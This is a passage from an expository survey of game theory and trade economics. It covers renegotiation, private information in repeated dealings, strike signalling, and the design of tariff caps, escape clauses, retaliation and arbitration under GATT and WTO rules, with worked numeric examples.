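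Private information does less harm if types eventually change and the parties are very patient. Escobar and Llanes (2016), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, study two players who cannot talk, one of whom has private and persistent costs. The informed player can reveal a change only by acting on it. When his costs rise he stops cooperating, and the other player does the same one period later. The parties lose a little each time his costs change, so they lose almost nothing overall if they interact often and changes are rare. To prevent abuse, the other player counts the hostile acts and punishes only when there have been too many. This works like the hospitals' quota and also requires the players to know how often costs normally change. Escobar and Llanes apply their model to the informal truces of the First World War, in which soldiers could not tell whether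 a raid was opportunism or an order from the enemy's commanders. They cite evidence that soldiers kept a tally of attacks.

Communication would usually help, but renegotiation limits how much. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) models an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker with different interests, as a senior official advises a minister. The facts are new each time, so there is no ratchet effect. If renegotiation were impossible, the minister could get his ideal outcome by threatening to ignore the official for ever after one lie. But both would want to cancel that punishment, because the minister needs the advice.

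The penance that worked in the prisoner's dilemma fails here. The minister will insist on a punishment only if it leaves him at least as well off as normal dealings. If normal dealings already give him his ideal outcome, any punishment that hurts the official would also leave him worse off. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that outcomes close to the ideal are also unattainable. The minister has to give something up, for example by hearing the truth and then choosing a compromise between his preferred policy and the official's. In one version of the model, he must give up more when the official is more biased. Their main proof assumes that each party can see the other's whole strategy after every decision, but the result also holds if they see only the facts, the advice and the decision.

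### Why frequent renegotiation can also produce efficiency

Strulovici (2016), in *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. An uninformed principal proposes contracts to an agent who has one of two types. In each round, the agent accepts the proposal or keeps the last contract he accepted. Negotiations then end with a small probability η, and the agent's current contract takes effect. Otherwise, the principal can propose a new one. As η approaches zero, every equilibrium approaches the same outcome, in which the two types get different contracts, both efficient.

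Coase conjectured in 1972 that a monopolist who sells a durable good and can cut its price at any moment will immediately sell at a price that every buyer will pay. In the two-period example, this would mean selling both periods of service for 1.9, with no waste and the lowest revenue in the table. Strulovici extends the idea to deals in which the parties can also vary quantity or quality. While the types are still mixed together, the parties can gain by improving the terms, and the principal cannot commit not to do so. The agent knows this and holds out for better terms, so the principal proposes nearly efficient contracts from the start. Strulovici warns that seeing little renegotiation does not show that it is difficult, since the parties may have allowed for it in their first contract.

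Earlier models often allowed only one chance to renegotiate. In a 2013 version of the paper, Strulovici argues that this gives the principal a hidden power to commit, because nobody can improve the terms after the last offer. Any fixed number of chances has the same effect when η is very small, because the principal lets all but the last chance pass and then makes the offer she would have made under full commitment.

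The most important difference between Strulovici's model and the ratchet models is what happens to a party after it reveals its type. Strulovici's contracts bind until both parties agree to replace them, so an agent who has accepted good terms keeps them whatever the principal learns, and each renegotiation can only improve his position. The high-value buyer in the two-period example has no such protection, because the seller sets a new price in the second period. Malcomson's worker also keeps whatever his contract promises, but the important promises in that model are ones no contract can enforce.

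Timing also matters, because the principal in Strulovici's model can improve an offer almost immediately, whereas a refusal in the two-period example loses a whole period of service. Strulovici makes the restrictive assumptions that only one side has private information and that both sides know they can gain by improving the terms until the types have separated. When both sides have private values and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies however often the parties make offers. Strulovici's result also relies on having only two types, whereas Malcomson's impossibility result requires a continuous range of types.

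Parties to a self-enforcing agreement lack the protection of a binding contract, but Strulovici observes that going back on an informal agreement still damages a party's reputation and makes later talks harder. If these consequences are serious enough, accepted terms may work almost like a contract, and a party can safely reveal more. If they are minor, the ratchet models fit better.

### What strikes reveal

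Under Strulovici's conditions, a firm and a union would settle almost at once. In a strike, delay may work as a signal, as it does in Cramton's model of repeated offers. The union has no reason to believe the firm's word alone, but a firm that sits through a strike gives evidence that its profits are low, because a very profitable firm loses more from each day of lost production.

If delay is a signal of this kind, longer strikes should end in lower wages. John Kennan and Robert Wilson (1989) compared several models of bargaining with data on how often strikes occur, how long they last and the terms on which they end. The evidence on wages is mixed. Sheena McConnell found that wage settlements in the United States were slightly lower after longer strikes, while David Card found no systematic relationship in Canadian contracts.

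Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy (1992) pointed out that a strike is only one kind of delay. American negotiations more often involve a holdout, in which workers stay on the job under the expired contract while talks continue. In their model, either kind of dispute signals how much the firm is willing to pay, and the union chooses between them. A strike becomes more attractive when inflation has eroded the old wage or when other jobs are easy to find. They found that strikes were more likely after a fall in real wages or in unemployment.

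This suggests that the old contract affects how wasteful a dispute is, because workers who find its terms acceptable can keep producing while they wait for the firm to reveal how profitable it is. The findings do not establish that private information causes disputes, since workers might also strike out of anger after a fall in real wages. Card's result is a more direct problem for the signalling account, because a union that learned from a long strike that profits were low should have settled for less. Holdouts are probably also weaker evidence of low profits than strikes, because a profitable firm still producing at an old, low wage has little reason to settle quickly.

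## Tariff agreements between governments with private political pressures

Governments that bargain over tariffs are in much the same position as Kennan's union and employer. Each can learn something about what the other will do later from what it does now. Governments seldom pay each other money, so a trade agreement has to work almost entirely through the tariffs it allows.

### Why governments want an agreement

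When a large country imposes a tariff, or tax on imports, its consumers buy less from abroad and foreign exporters have to accept a lower price. *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information* (Bagwell, 2009) uses a model that makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. Two countries trade two goods, and each imports one. At a price p, consumers in each country buy 1 − p units of a good, producers in the importing country supply p/2, and producers in the exporting country supply p.

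Under free trade the price is 4/7, or about 0.571, in both countries. A tariff of 0.05 per unit raises the price in the importing country to 0.60 and lowers the price exporters receive to 0.55. Foreign exporters therefore bear three sevenths of the tariff, and the importing government keeps all the revenue. Imports fall from 0.143 to 0.10, and a tariff of 1/6 would eliminate them.

If the importing government cares equally about all its citizens, this tariff raises its welfare by 0.075 and lowers the other country's by 0.1275. (All welfare figures are multiplied by 49 to clear a common denominator in the model.) Each government has the same incentive to tax the good it imports. Without an agreement, both impose the tariff and each ends up 0.0525 worse off than under free trade, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

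Governments often care more about some citizens than others. In particular, producers who compete with imports may press hard for protection. Bagwell represents this pressure by a weight w on their profits. A weight of 1 means that the government values their profits like anyone else's income, and a weight of 1.5 means that it counts each dollar of profit as $1.50. A tariff t is then worth (8w − 5)t − (34 − 4w)t² to the importing government and costs the exporting one 3t − 9t². The tariff that the importing government would choose alone is

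(8w − 5)/(4(17 − 2w))

Subtracting the exporting country's loss gives the joint welfare of the two governments, 8(w − 1)t − (25 − 4w)t². The tariff that maximises it, which Bagwell calls efficient, is

4(w − 1)/(25 − 4w)

With w = 1, a government would choose a tariff of 0.05, while the efficient tariff is 0. With w = 1.5, it would choose 0.125, while the efficient tariff is 0.105. The gap narrows as w rises because a high tariff leaves few foreign sales to harm. It disappears at w = 1.75, where both tariffs are 1/6.

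"Efficient" here means best for the two governments according to their own objectives, which include political weights. Someone who thinks governments should not favour protected industries would want free trade for any value of w.

Bagwell assumes that each government's weight is private, which seems a reasonable approximation. Foreign negotiators can see how many people an industry employs and perhaps how much it spends on lobbying, but they can't see how much the government minds disappointing it. They also have reason to doubt what the government tells them, since exaggerating its difficulties may allow it to set a higher tariff.

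### Fixed commitments and caps

Suppose that w is 1 with probability 0.4 and 1.5 with probability 0.6, independently in the two countries. Call a government low-pressure if its w is 1 and high-pressure if its w is 1.5. The two governments negotiate before either knows its type, and they can't make payments that depend on types.

Under a fixed tariff commitment, which the trade literature calls a strong binding, each government promises to apply exactly the stated tariff. Under a tariff cap, or weak binding, it promises not to exceed the stated tariff but may set a lower one. The table compares the best version of each with the alternatives.

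| Agreement | Low-pressure tariff | High-pressure tariff | Average joint welfare, relative to free trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commitment at 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.073 |
| No agreement | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.101 |
| Cap at 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Efficient tariffs | 0 | 0.105 | 0.126 |

The best fixed commitment is 0.061, the efficient tariff for the average weight of 1.3. In this example it is worse than no agreement, whichever type a government turns out to be. The efficient tariff for a low-pressure government is 0, but it would charge 0.05 without an agreement and 0.061 under the commitment. The efficient tariff for a high-pressure government is 0.105. Its tariff would be 0.020 too high without an agreement and 0.045 too low under the commitment.

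Bagwell shows that this can happen when the two weights are far apart. With these figures, the fixed commitment would do better than no agreement only if high pressure occurred more than about 96% of the time. If the higher weight were 1.35 and occurred 90% of the time, the fixed commitment would do better, at 0.080 compared with 0.069, because governments of either type would then charge well above the efficient tariff without an agreement.

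Under Bagwell's assumptions, a cap always does better than the best fixed commitment. Suppose a cap at 0.061 replaces the fixed commitment at 0.061. A high-pressure government still charges 0.061, because it would like to charge more. A low-pressure government lowers its tariff to 0.05, which is better for the two governments jointly. The cap now constrains only high-pressure governments, so the parties can raise it to 0.105, the efficient tariff under high pressure, without changing what low-pressure governments charge.

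The higher cap also raises the average tariff from 0.061 under the fixed commitment to 0.083, which is still below the average of 0.095 without any agreement. An agreement with lower tariffs is therefore not necessarily better for the governments that sign it.

The cap is never worse than no agreement, but here it closes only about 17% of the gap between no agreement and the first-best. All of the remaining loss comes from low-pressure governments, which charge 0.05 when they should charge 0. A cap low enough to restrain them would restrain high-pressure governments far too much.

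In this example the parties could do better by allowing only two tariffs, 0 and 0.105. A low-pressure government prefers a tariff of 0.05, which is slightly closer to 0 than to 0.105, so it chooses 0. A high-pressure government chooses 0.105. This rule is incentive compatible and reaches the first-best without payments.

This result holds only narrowly, though. If the higher weight were 1.45 instead of 1.5, its efficient tariff would be 0.094, and a low-pressure government would choose that tariff over 0. The best pair of tariffs would then be about 0.004 and 0.096, both above the efficient levels. Bagwell comments that such an agreement requires careful calibration and monitoring, which may be why real trade agreements do not take this form.

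### When a cap is the best rule

A better reason why they do not may be that political pressure can take more than two strengths. Suppose w can be anything between 1 and 1.6, and the parties still allow only tariffs of 0 and 0.105. A government with w = 1.05 should charge 0.010 but would like to charge 0.057. Since 0.057 is closer to 0.105 than to 0, it charges 0.105, so the agreement makes its tariff much worse.

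In *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, Amador and Bagwell (2013) asked when a tariff cap is the best rule that does not use payments. They treated the agreement as delegation, in which the parties decide together which tariffs to allow and the importing government picks one once it knows its political pressures.

The main alternative to a cap is to ban a band of tariffs below it. Some governments then lower their tariffs to the bottom of the band, which raises joint welfare because their tariffs were too high, and others raise theirs to the top, which lowers it. The ban also spreads tariffs further apart, which lowers joint welfare because the loss grows more than proportionally with a tariff's distance from its efficient level. The ban is less likely to raise joint welfare overall if high political weights are at least as common as low ones, since more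 governments then raise their tariffs than lower them.

Amador and Bagwell turn this into conditions that one can check. In the model used here, a cap is optimal if

- the average weight is above (7 + 8L)/12, where L is the lowest possible weight, which gives 1.25 for L = 1, and
- higher weights are at least as likely as lower ones, or become less likely only gradually.

The result also requires a government's own welfare to be at most twice as sharply curved as joint welfare. Here it is one and a half times as sharply curved.

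If the weight w is uniformly distributed between 1 and 1.6, the model's formula gives an optimal tariff cap of 0.094. Governments with weights above 1.3 charge the cap, and the others charge the tariff they prefer. The cap equals the efficient tariff for w = 1.45, the average weight among the governments it restrains. In the model, average joint welfare is 0.076 with no agreement, 0.078 with the cap and 0.100 in the first-best. The cap is the best rule possible under private information, but it closes only about 7% of the gap between no agreement and the first-best. If the highest weight were close to 1.75, the optimal cap would be close to 1/6 and would restrain almost no governments, so it would barely raise joint welfare above the level with no agreement.

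These small figures depend on the model's demand and supply curves, and probably should not be read as estimates for actual tariffs. The case for using a cap is stronger, because Amador and Bagwell obtained a similar result in a quite different model, in which tariffs do not change world prices but switch consumers from foreign brands to domestic ones. In that model, under comparable conditions on w, a cap is optimal when the elasticity of substitution between brands is at least 3. They cite estimates of this elasticity of 4.6 and 9.28.

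A cap also remains optimal in the linear model if the parties can require a government to go through wasteful procedures before it raises a tariff, as one kind of escape clause does. If governments can pay each other but some of the money is lost on the way, Amador and Bagwell's conditions in the linear model do not change as long as less than a third of each payment arrives. When enough of each payment arrives, governments can improve on a simple cap, and if none of the money were lost, they could reach the first-best. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules do not require such payments, and governments rarely use them to settle disputes there.

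The conditions also assume that the parties know how likely each weight is. *Random Cap* (2026) examines why caps should remain attractive when information varies so much across settings. It finds that a rule robust to this uncertainty can be a lottery over ordinary caps, though it notes that literal lotteries of this sort are uncommon.

### Keeping to the cap when pressures come and go

The analysis so far assumes that governments keep their agreements. To see whether they would, Bagwell next supposes that they interact every period and that a tariff above the cap ends the agreement, after which each government permanently sets the tariff it would choose alone.

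Take the example with weights of 1 and 1.5, and suppose first that types are transitory. A low-pressure government has no reason to cheat on the cap, because it already charges the tariff it likes best. A high-pressure government would gain 0.0109 by charging 0.125 instead of 0.105. If the agreement ends, each government expects to lose 0.0044 in every later period. The cap is therefore self-enforcing if

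0.0109 ≤ 0.0044 × δ/(1 − δ)

which means a discount factor of at least about 0.71. Less patient governments can still agree on a higher cap, which leaves less to gain by cheating. At δ = 0.5, the best cap they can sustain is about 0.114. Frequent pressure makes cooperation easier, because a collapse then raises the partner's tariff more often. If governments were under high pressure 90% of the time, they would need a δ of only about 0.62.

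The fixed commitment at 0.061 cannot survive however patient the governments are, because both expect to be better off after it collapses. The two-tariff rule can survive if δ is at least about 0.75. Governments need this much patience because those under low pressure now gain the most by cheating.

Bagwell assumes that the punishment is a permanent return to uncooperative tariffs, which both governments would rather cancel. He argues that governments that need an explicit agreement to cooperate are unlikely to coordinate on an elaborate punishment after the agreement breaks down. That is a fair reason to leave out schemes like the penance, but it does not explain why the governments would not sign the same cap again.

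The other assumption is that the agreement treats the two governments alike and attaches the same consequences to any tariff under the cap. This rules out trading favours over time, as when a government that charges a high tariff this year accepts a lower cap next year. Bagwell therefore establishes only how much a simple cap can achieve. The results on repeated dealing suggest that patient governments with transitory types could recover most of the remaining loss by trading favours.

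### When low pressure lasts

Political pressures usually outlast a single year. Suppose now that a government's weight never changes and that the two governments have agreed on the cap of 0.105. In the first period, a low-pressure government charges 0.05 and a high-pressure one charges 0.105, so each government learns the other's type.

A high-pressure government whose partner has charged 0.05 knows that its partner will keep charging 0.05 whether the agreement holds or collapses, because that is the tariff the partner likes best. Cheating by charging 0.125 therefore gains the government 0.0109 in every period and causes it no future loss, so it will not keep to the cap however patient it is.

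The same reasoning rules out every cap between 0.05 and 0.125. A cap above 0.125 would not restrain any government. A cap of 0.05 or less would make every government charge the same tariff, but a high-pressure government would be better off in a trade war, even against a partner as protectionist as itself. In this example, no single, constant cap can improve on having no agreement.

Bagwell calls this a ratchet effect, a case of no good deed going unpunished. A government that reveals it is under little political pressure faces a higher tariff because its partner learns that the government cannot threaten to retaliate. This mechanism differs slightly from the one in the models of buyers and workers, where the other side learns how much it can ask for.

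A low-pressure government could threaten something worse, such as a tariff of 1/6, which stops trade. But it would lose about 0.41 in each period it charged that tariff instead of 0.05, so its partner would doubt the threat. Bagwell acknowledges that a scheme that restarts, like the penance, might make harsher punishments credible if governments are patient. The result therefore holds for agreements that simply lapse when someone breaks them.

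Permanent types are an extreme case. If a government's weight changes occasionally, a partner under low pressure today may be able to retaliate later. Bagwell proves that the cap can then survive if governments are patient enough, and that they need more patience when pressures change more slowly. The table applies his condition to weights of 1 and 1.5 that are equally common in the long run.

| Chance that a government's pressure changes each period | Discount factor needed to sustain the cap of 0.105 |
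|---|---|
| 50% (transitory) | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.993 |

If a period is a year, governments that face pressures lasting a decade on average would have to discount the next year by no more than about 7%. Politicians who expect to leave office sooner may well be less patient. Governments that are too impatient can raise the cap until a high-pressure government no longer wants to break it. Bagwell therefore predicts larger and longer-lasting gaps between capped and applied tariffs where pressures are more persistent.

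The cap can be harder to sustain when governments observe each other's pressures directly, because a high-pressure government then knows for certain when its partner is weak. When pressures are private, it can only infer from last period's tariff that its partner was weak then, and the partner may have changed since. With a 10% chance of change, the discount factor needed to sustain the cap is 0.928 if pressures are private and 0.936 if they are public. The difference is small here, but it contradicts the common view that transparency always helps cooperation.

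### Hiding weakness and cutting tariffs in steps

A low-pressure government may respond by pretending to be strong. Suppose that both types pool by always charging the cap, and that each government takes a lower tariff as a sign of weakness and returns to uncooperative tariffs. Neither government learns the other's type, so both still have to fear retaliation. The result is the same as under a fixed commitment, but the governments choose not to use their freedom to charge less than the cap.

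Pooling, where both types charge the same tariff, doesn't work with weights of 1 and 1.5. At a pooled tariff of 0.061, a high-pressure government could leave the agreement and gain 0.116 a period from its own higher tariff, while losing only 0.043 a period from its partner's. Pooling does work if the higher weight is 1.35 and occurs 90% of the time. The pooled tariff is then 0.064, and a high-pressure government that left would gain 0.040 a period starting immediately and lose 0.048 a period starting in the next period, so it stays if δ is at least about 0.83.

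A low-pressure government then charges a tariff of 0.064, although it would prefer 0.05 and both countries would gain from the lower rate. Average joint welfare is 0.080, against 0.069 without an agreement and 0.085 if the parties could hold to the best cap. The welfare loss from concealment is modest in this case. When the two weights are far enough apart that pooling breaks down, the governments need some other arrangement.

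Governments can instead let the agreement change in response to what they learn. In Bagwell's two-stage version, the first-period cap is 0.125, high enough that each government charges its preferred tariff and so reveals its type. From the second period on, each government has its own cap, set slightly below that preferred tariff. With weights of 1 and 1.5 and δ = 0.9, for example, the later caps could be 0.03 for a low-pressure government and 0.105 for a high-pressure one.

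This provides the threat that the single cap lacked. A low-pressure government sets a tariff of 0.03 and would return to 0.05 if the agreement collapsed, lowering its partner's welfare by 0.046 a period. A high-pressure partner gains only 0.011 a period by cheating. Every type does better than without an agreement, whichever type its partner turns out to be. After the first period, average joint welfare is 0.119, compared with 0.105 under a single cap with transitory types. Persistent types make the uniform cap unworkable, but they also let governments use what they learn about each other in later periods.

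The agreement must give the low-pressure government no reason to pose as high-pressure. If that government charged a tariff of 0.125 in the first period, it would lose 0.169 in that period, but it could then charge 0.05 instead of 0.03 in every later period, a gain of 0.012 each time. At δ = 0.9 the later gains are worth 0.108 in total, which is less than the initial loss, so the government is honest. Above a δ of about 0.93, it would rather pose. The ratchet effect thus returns in its usual form, in which patience makes a party more reluctant to reveal its private information.

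The parties could respond by asking low-pressure governments for a smaller tariff cut, to only about 0.042 if δ is 0.99. Or they could lengthen the first stage, so that a government has to charge 0.125 for longer to qualify for the higher cap. At δ = 0.99, a first stage of seven periods would be enough to make it unprofitable for a low-pressure government to pose as a high-pressure one.

Renegotiation does some good here. Two governments that have both charged 0.05 know that they are both under low pressure, and both would gain by reopening the agreement and cutting their tariffs from 0.03 to 0. A government that poses as high-pressure misses its partner's cut, so if both expect low-pressure pairs to renegotiate in this way, the gain from posing falls from 0.012 a period to about 0.004. The information each government reveals leads to concessions from both, whereas in the buyer-seller model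 only the seller benefited from the information.

Bagwell claims that his two-stage agreement works for any positive discount factor if the cuts are small enough, but not that it is the best agreement possible. It offers a reason for governments to reduce tariffs over successive rounds of talks, and suggests that the gap between capped and applied tariffs should be widest early on. Bagwell mentions this as a possible explanation for the larger gaps among developing countries, many of which joined the WTO system late.

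Onder (2009), in *Starting Small in Free Trade Agreements*, explains gradualism with a different kind of private information. One government proposes the terms, but only its partner knows how often domestic politics will push the partner towards protection. A partner that rarely faces this pressure keeps to the agreement even when it does, while one that often faces it cheats each time. The more goods the agreement covers, the more the proposing government loses if its partner cheats, so it starts with a few goods and adds others as it becomes more confident in its partner.

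Suppose a government thinks the two kinds of partner are equally likely, and that the unreliable kind has a shock, and so cheats, half the time. After one period without cheating, the government puts the chance that its partner is reliable at two thirds. After two such periods it puts the chance at four fifths, and after three at eight ninths. The government is learning whether it can trust its partner, whereas governments in Bagwell's model learn whether their partner could retaliate.

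An unreliable partner may also hide its unreliability by cooperating at first. Where shocks are so common that it would rather cheat at once, only the prospect of a wider agreement keeps it cooperating. If passing one more test will bring the agreement to full coverage, it delays cheating by a period so that it can cheat on more goods. Onder finds that a government that is sufficiently optimistic about its partner does better to test it at the outset with a broad agreement, and that patient governments are more likely to do so. Private information alone therefore does not always call for starting small, which is a response to moderate or low confidence in the partner.

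Onder points to the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 and the 1965 car agreement between the United States and Canada as narrow deals that helped make wider ones possible. Other narrow deals, such as the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, stayed within their sector. Neither pattern shows that private information is the cause, because earlier models by Robert Staiger and others produce gradual tariff cuts without it. For example, workers in protected industries may lose their specialised skills only as they move to other jobs, which steadily weakens the case for protection.

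## Escape clauses, compensation and retaliation as rules for renegotiation

In Bagwell's models, tariff caps stay in force until a government breaks one, and then the agreement collapses. Actual trade law also gives governments ways to exceed a cap while the rest of the agreement continues. The problem with each is how to stop governments from using it when they are under little pressure.

### How a government can reopen its promise

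The rules come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that now forms part of WTO law. There are three main routes:

- Safeguards are temporary. Under Article XIX of GATT, a government can exceed a cap when a surge of imports causes or threatens serious injury to a domestic industry. The exporting countries could originally respond by withdrawing concessions of about the same value.
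- Renegotiation under Article XXVIII is permanent. A government that wants a higher cap negotiates with the main exporters and usually offers lower tariffs on other goods. If the talks fail it can raise the tariff anyway, and the exporters can then withdraw equivalent concessions.
- Dispute settlement is for disagreements about whether a government has broken the rules. If it loses and does not comply, the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body can authorise its partner to retaliate up to a set amount. The WTO cannot force a government to change its tariff.

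The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards changed the rules of GATT's escape clause. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, explain that exporters must now wait three years before retaliating against a safeguard that meets certain criteria. In return, a government that has protected an industry with a safeguard must wait as long as that protection lasted before doing so again.

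Governments have a reason to overuse these routes because foreign exporters bear part of the cost of a tariff and trading partners cannot verify political pressure.

### A clause that costs nothing to use

Bagwell and Staiger model an escape clause as a second, higher tariff cap for exceptional times, using the previous section's tariff model with transitory political weights.

Suppose the normal cap is 0.03 and the escape cap is 0.105. A low-pressure government, with a weight of 1, wants to charge 0.05. It claims exceptional pressure, charges 0.05 and faces no penalty. The normal cap therefore restrains no government, and the result is the same as under a single cap of 0.105.

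The same thing happens with any pair of caps. A government invokes the clause whenever it wants a tariff above the normal cap, so the normal cap never constrains it. A free escape clause can therefore never improve on the best single cap, as Bagwell and Staiger prove. The proof requires both that governments have private information and that they may set tariffs below the cap. If either condition fails, a two-step agreement could do better.

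### Three ways to make the clause costly

The parties can require a government that uses the escape clause to charge one fixed higher tariff. The rule in the previous section, which allowed only a tariff of 0 or 0.105, was of this kind. It worked because 0.105 was too high to tempt a low-pressure government.

A fixed escape tariff can also make an agreement self-enforcing among less patient governments. Suppose that once in a hundred periods a government has a weight of 1.7, instead of its usual 1 or 1.5, and would like to charge 0.158. It would gain so much by breaking a cap of 0.105 that the cap is self-enforcing only if δ is at least about 0.95. If a clause lets governments charge exactly 0.158, a government with a weight of 1.7 uses it and has no reason to cheat. A government with a weight of 1.5 would like 0.125, which is closer to 0.105 than to 0.158, so it keeps to the cap. The agreement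 is then self-enforcing if δ is at least about 0.71.

If pressure can take any value in a range, fixing the escape tariff in this way forces some governments that use the clause to set higher tariffs than they want, which hurts them and their partners. WTO law does not fix escape tariffs like this. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that discretion may do similar harm, because a government that is free to respond to its producers may protect them more than it would have chosen to in advance.

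Suppose the weights are 1 and 1.45, so that the efficient tariffs are 0 and 0.094. A low-pressure government would gain about 0.018, in the same units as before, by charging 0.094 instead of 0. If using the higher tariff requires paying the partner that amount, a low-pressure government has no incentive to claim that it faces high pressure. A high-pressure government gains 0.371 from the higher tariff, so it is willing to pay.

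The partner loses 0.202 from the higher tariff, so the payment needs to cover only about 9% of its loss. Full compensation would also keep governments honest, but it is harder to enforce because a high-pressure government can refuse to pay. If high pressure occurs 60% of the time, δ must be at least about 0.73 for the agreement to hold with the smaller payment, and about 0.89 with full compensation.

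Bagwell and Staiger prove that sufficiently patient governments can reach the first-best with such payments, even when pressure varies over a continuous range, in which case the payment rises with the tariff. Voluntary export restraints had an effect similar to a cash payment, because the exporting country limited its own sales and its firms kept the extra profit from the higher price. The WTO banned these restraints, but Bagwell and Staiger's result lends some support to GATT's earlier tolerance of them.

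In the earlier case, weights are uniformly distributed between 1 and 1.6, and the best single cap, 0.094, restrains governments with weights above 1.3. The parties now add a clause that allows tariffs up to 0.104. If governments can use it without a waiting period or other penalty, every government with a weight above 1.3 will do so, which is half of them.

Now suppose that a government that uses the clause must keep to 0.094 in the next period. At δ = 0.9, only governments with weights above about 1.37 use the clause, which is 38% of those allowed to use it. The others save it for a time when they may need it more. This waiting period works like the hospitals' quota, because a government that makes a claim today gives up a claim tomorrow.

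Bagwell and Staiger prove that this arrangement is better than the best single cap if weights are uniformly distributed, governments are patient and the two caps are close together. In the example, the gain is only about 0.0003 a period, which adds roughly a fifth to the small benefit of the single cap. The result helps justify the waiting period in the Agreement on Safeguards, but it does not establish that a waiting period is as effective as the compensation it partly replaced.

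### Retaliation without a breakdown

Martin and Vergote (2008), in *On the role of retaliation in trade agreements*, studied a similar model but let tariffs depend on past conduct in more complicated ways. They first confirmed that payments can restore efficiency, because a government that pays its partner for the whole effect of its tariff on the partner's terms of trade chooses the efficient tariff out of self-interest.

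Export taxes or subsidies can serve the same purpose. In the example with weights of 1 and 1.5, the efficient tariff for a high-pressure government is 0.105. The importing country could instead charge a tariff of 0.060 while the exporting country taxed its exports at 0.045. Consumers and producers would face the same prices, but the exporting country would collect three sevenths of the revenue. The price at the border would not change, so a low-pressure government would gain nothing by exaggerating the pressure it faces. Martin and Vergote set this method aside because the WTO restricts export subsidies, but that objection may not always apply, since the exporting country in this example only has to tax its exports.

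If governments can use only import tariffs, a higher tariff in one country must lead to a higher tariff in the other. Martin and Vergote distinguish between reciprocity, where the partner's tariff rises in the same period, and retaliation, where it rises later.

Reciprocity is always somewhat inefficient, because an efficient tariff depends only on the pressure in the country that charges it, while a tariff under reciprocity also depends on the pressure in the other country. The theorem does not give the size of the loss. With weights of 1 and 1.45, the partner needs to add only about 0.003 to its own tariff to deter a low-pressure government from exaggerating, and the loss is about half a percent of the gains from the agreement. The loss is probably larger when pressure varies continuously, because every government is then tempted to exaggerate slightly.

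Retaliation can avoid nearly all of the loss if governments are patient enough. Like the colluding firms that traded market share, a government that claims high pressure today must give something up to its partner later. With only tariffs available, it does this by letting the partner charge relatively high tariffs in later periods. Martin and Vergote conclude from the folk theorem of Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin that patient governments can come as close as they like to full efficiency, but only by using retaliation.

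Martin and Vergote also describe a simple scheme in which one of the two governments is favoured at any time. In some periods, both charge efficient tariffs according to the pressure they report, and a higher report makes a government more likely to lose its favoured position or to stay out of favour. In the remaining periods, the favoured government enjoys better terms. Suppose that the per-period advantage of being favoured is as large as the welfare difference between the strongest and the weakest report. By their formula, the governments can then charge efficient tariffs in nearly a third of periods if the discount factor δ is close to 1 and in about a quarter if δ is 0.9. The scheme does not work if δ is below two thirds.

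Retaliatory tariffs are therefore part of normal cooperation in this model. With public information, an efficient agreement would need only the threat of them. Martin and Vergote use their model to interpret the spread of antidumping duties, which a government can aim at a single exporting country, whereas a safeguard has to apply to all exporters. But antidumping duties are also easier to impose, so governments might prefer them even if they had no wish to retaliate.

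### What an arbitrator's estimate is worth

Neither model includes anyone who can judge whether a claim of pressure is true. An arbitrator who is right more often than wrong can reduce the compensation that honest governments must pay.

The low-pressure government would gain 0.018 by exaggerating, so without an arbitrator every government that charges the higher tariff must give up at least 0.018. If an arbitrator judges each claim correctly 80% of the time, and a government pays only when its claim is rejected, compensation of 0.022 is enough to deter a false claim. An honest government pays this only 20% of the time, so its expected compensation is 0.0044, three quarters less than without an arbitrator. A perfect arbitrator would reduce expected compensation to zero, and one who guessed would not reduce it at all.

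This matters most if compensation is wasteful, as it usually is when it takes the form of retaliatory tariffs. Beshkar, in *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements* (2016), worked out the best agreement under these conditions, and allowed the governments to renegotiate both before and after the ruling. One government's pressure is either high or low, and its partner cannot tell which. The agreement works as follows:

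1. The partner offers to accept a tariff somewhat above the normal cap.
2. A low-pressure government accepts the offer, and the dispute ends.
3. A high-pressure government refuses, and the case goes to the arbitrator.
4. The arbitrator recommends either the normal cap or a higher safeguard tariff.
5. The government exceeds the recommended tariff in either case, and its partner retaliates up to a limit. The limit is lower if the arbitrator accepted the government's claim.

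The partner offers a lenient settlement in step 1 because the arbitrator might wrongly accept a false claim. Retaliation never fully compensates the partner, since its only purpose is to deter false claims and retaliating more than that requires would be wasteful. If every tariff increase required the partner's consent, there would be too much retaliation, because the partner would demand enough to cover at least its whole loss.

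Beshkar uses the model to explain why the WTO relaxed the right to compensation. If arbitrators become better at judging claims, the best agreement has lower caps, larger permitted escapes and less retaliation. Bagwell and Staiger raised a similar possibility but left open whether WTO investigations could replace the incentives that compensation provides.

The evidence on rulings gives Beshkar's model mixed support. Beshkar cites a finding that the Dispute Settlement Body rules against the defending government in more than 88% of disputes about trade remedies, a category that includes safeguards and antidumping duties. Alan Sykes and others argue that its rulings have made safeguards too hard to use. In Beshkar's model, the best design includes some bias of this kind, although he accepts that the actual bias may be too large. The model fits the evidence on compliance less well. It implies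 that no government keeps to the recommended tariff after a ruling, but complainants allege immediate non-compliance in only about one in five cases with a final ruling. Beshkar also assumes that an outside party enforces the tariffs, so the model does not show that governments would keep to his scheme voluntarily.

An arbitrator can also help when a breach is hard to see. A government can protect an industry with slow customs checks or awkward product standards instead of a tariff. A trading partner may notice only that its exports have fallen, which weak demand could also cause. If the partner retaliates based on its own impressions, the government cannot tell whether the complaint is honest, as in the late-delivery example when only the buyer could see the deliveries.

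Beshkar describes Jee-Hyeong Park's 2011 paper on hidden trade barriers as one of two papers that model the WTO as a signalling device and find that arbitration is beneficial. Arbitration plausibly helps because both governments can see a public ruling, and so can agree on when retaliation should start and stop even if the ruling is sometimes wrong. Neither paper allows the governments to settle before the ruling or renegotiate after it.

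### When both governments know the facts

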